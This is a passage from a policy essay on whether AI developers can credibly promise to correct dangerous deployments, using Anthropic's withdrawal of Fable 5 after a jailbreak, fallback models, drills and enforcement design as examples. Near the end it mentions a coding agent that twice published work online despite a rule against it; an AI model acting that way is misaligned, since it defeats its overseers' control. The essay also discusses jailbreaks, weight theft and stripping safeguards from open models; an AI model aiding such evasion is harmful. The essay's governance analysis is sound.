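Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but doing so caused more false alarms. Users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

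### Hours to withdraw, weeks to restore

Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw Fable 5 and more than 18 days to restore it. Training the classifier probably accounts for little of the difference, because engineers can train and evaluate one in an afternoon if the company's 2025 figures still apply. Most of the time probably went into establishing what Amazon had found and satisfying the government. A developer that restricts a model on its own initiative might restore it sooner, but once a government is involved, the developer can't decide alone when a repair is good enough.

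The case is evidence that a developer can restrict access well within a month. It is weaker evidence that a developer can make repairs that quickly, because the engineers had a description of one narrow technique and nobody could use it while they worked. A universal jailbreak that exploited a basic weakness could take much longer to fix.

The government's order started this correction, not a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Anthropic believed that the technique gave attackers nothing new, so if it had promised to act when its own estimate of risk approached T, the correction window would probably never have started.

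The fast withdrawal hurt users. Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. Within days, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Axios reports fears that, to avoid similar orders, developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on. The withdrawal may also have had little effect on foreign competitors. Moussouris argued in July that it had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who partly train their models on the output of American ones, but had not slowed them down.

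A narrower restriction would be less disruptive. Anthropic can adjust the safety margin of its classifiers, presumably without training new ones. A developer could widen this margin for cybersecurity as soon as it confirmed a serious jailbreak, then narrow it again once a repair was ready. The stricter setting may not catch every jailbreak, so the developer would first have to test it against the reported attack.

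### What a correction can't reach

A developer can correct only the copies of a model that it controls. Techzine, a technology news site, points out that people can already remove a downloadable model's tendency to refuse and run it offline on their own computers. The developer can stop new downloads and publish a safer version, but an attacker who has the old version has no reason to switch. The developer therefore has to show before release that the risk will stay below T even if people remove every safeguard.

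Downloadable models also limit how long correcting another developer's model helps. Moussouris expects many foreign and downloadable models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she is right, withdrawing a leading model keeps a dangerous ability from attackers only until then. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that reproduced Amazon's exploit demonstration, is already openly available, so an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to it the same evening. The withdrawal would then have reduced the risk from Fable 5 but given the public little protection.

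Thieves can also take a closed model out of its developer's control. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report considers attackers who steal the weights for private use and attackers who distribute a stolen copy without safeguards. The company thought both unlikely. Its security measures included requiring two people to approve certain actions and limiting how much data could leave its systems, which makes files as large as a model's weights harder to steal. However, it designed these measures to stop thieves other than states. It also argued that it would notice if a thief made a stolen copy widely available, and would act to shut it down. That might work for a copy on a public website, but the company couldn't correct one on a private server.

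A developer also cannot take back help that an attacker already has. Anthropic concedes that a novice might quickly get a detailed plan from a model and then carry it out without further help. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis because it thought that attackers would gain far more from weeks or months of advice. A developer can still try to find the people who used a jailbreak, ban them and report them to the police. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5 to help it study and counter jailbreaks, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). A developer that kept records for only 30 days and took 60 days to notice a jailbreak would have lost its records of who used it in the first 30 days.

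### Fallback models

A developer can restrict a model faster and with less disruption by preparing a substitute in advance. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its other models stayed available, and Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8. His script still failed, as would any program that had no instructions for switching models. Anthropic could let customers choose in advance to have all their requests go to Opus 4.8 during a withdrawal, as already happens to requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. It would also need enough spare computing capacity to run the older model for everyone at once.

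A fallback has to be safe against the threat that prompted the restriction. Opus 4.8, the fallback in this case, was among the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so a user blocked by the new classifier could probably have got the same help from it. That was acceptable if the help was harmless, as Anthropic believed, but if the government was right, switching to the fallback would not have reduced the risk. Developers should therefore test the fallback against a range of dangerous requests before they need it, and keep an even less capable model ready in case the first fallback could also help with the threat.

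### Drills

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before releasing a model, to be confident they can finish within the planned time. In such a drill, a red-teamer could submit a new jailbreak without warning the engineers. Managers would record how long staff took to confirm the report, retrain the classifier, evaluate it and deploy it. They would stop timing only after the red-teamer had tried again and failed. The developer could rehearse a restriction separately by switching a small group of volunteers to the fallback model.

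Drills would provide better evidence than the written policy Clymer and colleagues cite for claim C2.1, that the developer will correct the deployment within one month. But a developer would need many drills to be confident. If it completed ten typical repairs in a row, each within 30 days, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in four repairs would take longer. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 20 would take longer, it would need 59 successes in a row.

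Even 59 drills would reveal little about attacks that require a new kind of defence, because the red team can submit only jailbreaks it knows how to make. To prepare for such attacks, the developer should rehearse the decision to restrict access. A useful drill would give staff a jailbreak they cannot fix by day 30 and test whether they can switch customers to the fallback before that day ends.

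## Would the developer keep its word?

Claim C2.1 in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues is that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month. The only evidence for this claim is the policy that makes the promise. A company that meant to break the promise could publish the same policy, so readers can't tell from the policy whether the developer intends to keep it. Claim C3, that the developer will keep the safeguards in place throughout the deployment, also rests mainly on the developer's stated policies.

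### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A promise changes what other people do only if they expect the promiser to keep it, and they have reason to doubt him if keeping it will later be against his interest. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and would like to release his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim gladly promises silence, but both men know he will have no reason to stay silent once he is free. Schelling's solution was for the victim to reveal a damaging secret about himself, so that the kidnapper could punish him for talking. A promise becomes a credible commitment when the promiser gives up some of his freedom to break it, or arranges to suffer if he does.

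Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that governments face a similar difficulty, which economists call time inconsistency. The best plan to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is a flood plain where a government doesn't want people to build. Its best announcement is that it will never pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the better choice. People who foresee this build anyway, so the announcement can fail even if everyone in the government is honest.

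Before release, a promise to correct a deployment within a fixed time helps the developer argue that the deployment is safe and reassure customers and regulators. By the time a correction is due, the developer has already had those benefits, and only the burden of keeping the promise remains. Managers who sincerely meant to restrict the model on day 30 may find good reasons on day 29 to wait another two weeks, such as a repair that is nearly ready or a hospital that relies on the service.

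### A simple test

A rough test can show when a purely self-interested company would keep its promise. It complies if

C < L + q × S

C is what the correction would cost the company, for example in refunds and lost customers. L is the company's own expected loss if it doesn't correct the deployment. S is the sanction for breaking the promise, including fines and lost trust, and q is the chance that someone who can impose the sanction notices the breach. The amounts in the table are invented.

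| Situation | C | L | q | S | L + q × S | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders see little | $300 million | $20 million | 0.3 | $500 million | $170 million | No |
| Outsiders see nearly everything | $300 million | $20 million | 0.9 | $500 million | $470 million | Yes |
| Certain detection, but a $3 million fine is the only sanction | $300 million | $20 million | 1 | $3 million | $23 million | No |
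| Outsiders see little, but a narrow restriction is enough | $60 million | $20 million | 0.3 | $500 million | $170 million | Yes |

If C is $300 million, the developer keeps its promise once the chance of detection exceeds 56%. The fine in the third row is the maximum for a repeated violation under the New York and Illinois laws, so nearly all of the sanction would have to come from other sources. A good fallback model matters for honesty as well as speed because, as the last row shows, a developer that can restrict one category of requests has much less reason to break its promise than one that has to withdraw the whole model.

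L can be much smaller than the total harm from a late correction. Anthropic listed some of its own possible losses in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions lawsuits over harm caused by its models. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic also warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Such spillovers weaken the incentive to correct, because part of the damage from Anthropic's own failures would fall on its rivals, and Anthropic could suffer from their failures however careful it was.

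A developer also makes its promise before it knows C, the cost of the correction. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the correction will cost $1 billion instead of $300 million. Breaking the promise would cost the company only $520 million even if it were certain to be caught, so it would break the promise in the $1 billion case. On these figures, nobody could be more than about 90% confident in C2.1, well below the 99.5% that each claim in the safety case might need.

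The test doesn't account for conscience. Some managers would keep a promise even at a loss, because they had made it or because they worried about the people a jailbreak might hurt. Companies' records on earlier promises give some idea of how far to rely on conscience.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean the company would pause if it couldn't protect a model well enough. Version 3.0 removed that language in February 2026.

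Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a capability threshold, so its evidence made a weak case for action by other companies and governments. Second, American politics had turned towards growth and competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited the example of a standard for protecting model weights against the most capable states, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

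Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund, who study AI governance at GovAI, point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. This exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the pledge was binding.

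Some of those people felt misled. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post about the rewrite on the forum LessWrong, accepts that it had been easy to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company like this. That is one person's recollection, but it suggests that some staff also believed the promise, even though Anthropic's board could rewrite the policy.

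Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking a clear pledge would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits a high risk and defends the decision to go ahead. They became more positive after studying the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

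A correction promise could create a similar incentive. A larger sanction for missing the deadline makes the developer more tempted to estimate the risk at just below the threshold T, which avoids the sanction and is harder to detect than a broken promise.

The episode also fits the pattern Kydland and Prescott described. Anthropic made the pledge years before keeping it would have required a sacrifice, and withdrew it as that time approached. It did announce and explain the change rather than quietly break the pledge, and it kept its existing safeguards. But the prospect of losing trust didn't stop it, and a developer could drop a 30-day correction window in the same way before the first jailbreak that would be expensive to fix.

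Anthropic's argument about competition applies less well to corrections than to pauses in development. A company that stops training may fall behind for good, but one that restricts a public model for three weeks can continue its research, though it loses revenue and perhaps some customers. The argument is somewhat stronger when attackers can get the same help from rivals' models, because the restriction then costs the company money and protects few people.

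Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't settle whether the company would keep its word. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but says it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting. It may depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports the departure. The policy sets no deadline for correcting a public deployment, though it gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

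### Promises that companies can keep cheaply

Anthropic has kept some of its newer promises. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and it published its first in February and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It also finished its system for finding jailbreaks ahead of schedule, although Williams and Freund observe that the company sets such goals and judges its own progress. Publishing a report costs little compared with restricting a leading product, so even the self-interested company in the test would usually publish on time. These successes are better evidence of good organisation than of willingness to give up revenue.

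In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using their public disclosures. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with just over 80%. For the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that kept a promise but published no evidence could score zero, so the grades partly measure openness. None of the eight commitments set a deadline for correcting a deployment. Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the content of companies' written safety frameworks, not whether the companies would follow them.

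### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic took costly precautions without having promised to act by a deadline. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI had paused a major training run because of cyber risks. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

Anthropic took similar precautions. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve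 safety*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, adds that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

| Precaution | What stopped | Did customers lose a model they were using? | Who chose to stop? |
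|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, February to June | General release | No | Anthropic |
| Fable 5, June | Public access | Yes | The US government |
| OpenAI's training run, August | Training | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Planned release | No | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's newer models, November | General release and the start of training | No | Anthropic |

The public lost a model it was already using in only one of these cases, and then the developer acted under a government order. The other precautions show that both companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, but they give little evidence of whether either would take a popular model away from paying customers. A delayed release disappoints people waiting for a product, but it doesn't break anyone's software or cause existing customers to demand refunds.

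A safeguard that inconveniences current customers is closer to a correction. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin questioned Anthropic's record, Amodei replied by listing costly choices the company had made, including its aggressive filtering of biology questions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these choices came at substantial cost but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The filter affects paying users every day, but a customer who signs up for a filtered model loses less than one whose model changes overnight.

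Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic could check the training delay, because outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the work that would determine when training could start. The S-1, filed on 26 October, had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and the blogger accepts that some delay is likely because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. But the company alone decides when it is satisfied. If a correction commitment relied on a similar pause, it would be hard to tell whether the developer had kept it.

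Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Yet Anthropic delayed its own training. This suggests that the company is willing to act cautiously but wants to decide when. An optimist about Anthropic can expect it to correct many dangerous deployments without a promise. A safety case needs more than that expectation, because it has to hold even if the company's leaders, finances or views on risk change.

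### Making a breach harder

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. They suggested a two-year delay before new economic rules took effect. A developer could apply both ideas to a correction window. It would publish the trigger, the number of days and the default action, and any extension would apply only to windows that open at least 90 days after the extension is announced, so the developer could not extend the deadline for a jailbreak it was already correcting.

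Under Anthropic's current procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, without advance notice.

A named official can make clear who is responsible. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. However, the officer shares the final judgement on risk with the chief executive, and the listed duties do not include a power to restrict a released model over the chief executive's objection. For a correction promise, it would be better if the officer could restrict access alone but restoring it required a second person's agreement. The company would also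 have to protect the officer from dismissal for using this power. The trust might provide that protection, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule it.

Keeping the promise takes less courage if the correction happens by default. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that twice published its work online despite a written rule against it, and concludes that checks built into the software are binding in a way that written instructions are not. A developer could similarly program its system to send the affected requests to a fallback model on day 30 unless two named people cancel the switch. They could still cancel it, but the company could no longer break its promise by doing nothing, and the system would record who cancelled.

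Records are useful only if the developer can't rewrite them. For each serious jailbreak, the log would need to show when the report arrived, each estimate of the risk, and every change to the deadline. The developer could send an auditor a copy of each entry as it made it. Anthropic already commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. If its policy contained a deadline for corrections, the reviewers could also check whether Anthropic met it.

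Evaluators who work inside the company could learn of a breach within days rather than at a yearly review. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. In the test, they could move q from 0.3 towards 0.9, but only if they could tell someone with the power to impose a sanction. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports are a useful model. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information. Embedded evaluators would need at least as much freedom, and a way to tell a regulator directly about details too dangerous to publish.

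Employees can also help hold a developer to its word. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees, accept anonymous reports of violations, and not use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns. The more people know that a correction window has opened, the harder it is for the developer to miss the deadline without anyone speaking up. But employees often own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to stay quiet.

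The drills that Clymer and colleagues recommend can also make the promise easier to keep, because customers who have practised switching to a fallback lose less in a real switch. Drills are weaker evidence of the company's willingness to keep the promise. An exercise with volunteers requires almost no sacrifice from the company, but moving a tenth of its paying customers to the fallback for an hour would show that managers can accept some complaints.

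Penalties act on S directly. Schelling remarked that the right to be sued is valuable to a company because nobody would sign a contract with a firm they couldn't take to court. A developer could use this right by depositing, for example, $400 million with a trustee, who would give the money away if an auditor found that the deadline had passed without a correction. With a 90% chance of detection and no other sanction, breaking the promise would cost an expected $360 million plus the $20 million from L, which is more than the $300 million cost of the correction. The auditor would need authority to decide when the window had opened, because otherwise the developer could protect its deposit by disputing the trigger.

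### The danger of vaguer promises

Stronger enforcement can backfire if the developer chooses the wording. A company that expects to pay $300 million for keeping a precise promise, or $500 million for breaking it, has good reason to promise "timely and appropriate action" instead. If the vaguer wording cuts the chance of proving a breach to 10%, the expected cost of breaking the promise, L + q × S, falls to $70 million. The larger sanction would then leave the public with a weaker commitment than a precise promise backed only by the company's reputation.

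Developers may already be responding in this way. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Calvin, as reported by Mowshowitz, charges that Anthropic was the first company to write such a separate framework, that it is weaker than the voluntary policy, and that it contains nothing binding on internal deployments. In Version 3.4, Anthropic gives a more innocent explanation, that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of adding every legal obligation. Both may be true, and either way the public could be reading a more ambitious document than the one a court could enforce.

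A regulator or a large customer could limit this by requiring the promise to include a trigger, a number of days and a default action, while letting the developer choose the number. A cautious developer might choose 90 days. But customers could compare that number with a competitor's, and the developer would have to explain in its safety case why harm takes longer than 90 days.

### What could support claim C2.1

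C2.1 would be easier to check as three smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would add little |
|---|---|---|
| The window will open when it should | An indicator agreed before release; time-stamped reports copied to an outsider | The developer's promise to monitor risk |
| Staff can restrict access before it closes | Timed drills; a working switch to a fallback model that an auditor has tested | A written response plan |
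| Managers will let the restriction happen | Past corrections of public models; an officer who can act alone; a penalty larger than a high estimate of the cost | Delays to training or to a new release |

Embedded evaluators could support all three claims, because they could watch the indicator, attend the drills and report a cancelled restriction. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 supports only the claim about staff, because the company was following a government order.

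The claim about managers is the hardest to support, and a developer making its first correction promise will have no past corrections to cite. It would have to rely on the officer's powers and the penalty, and prepare a narrow restriction to keep the likely cost low. Each time it restricted a profitable model on schedule without a government order, it would have better evidence for its next safety case.
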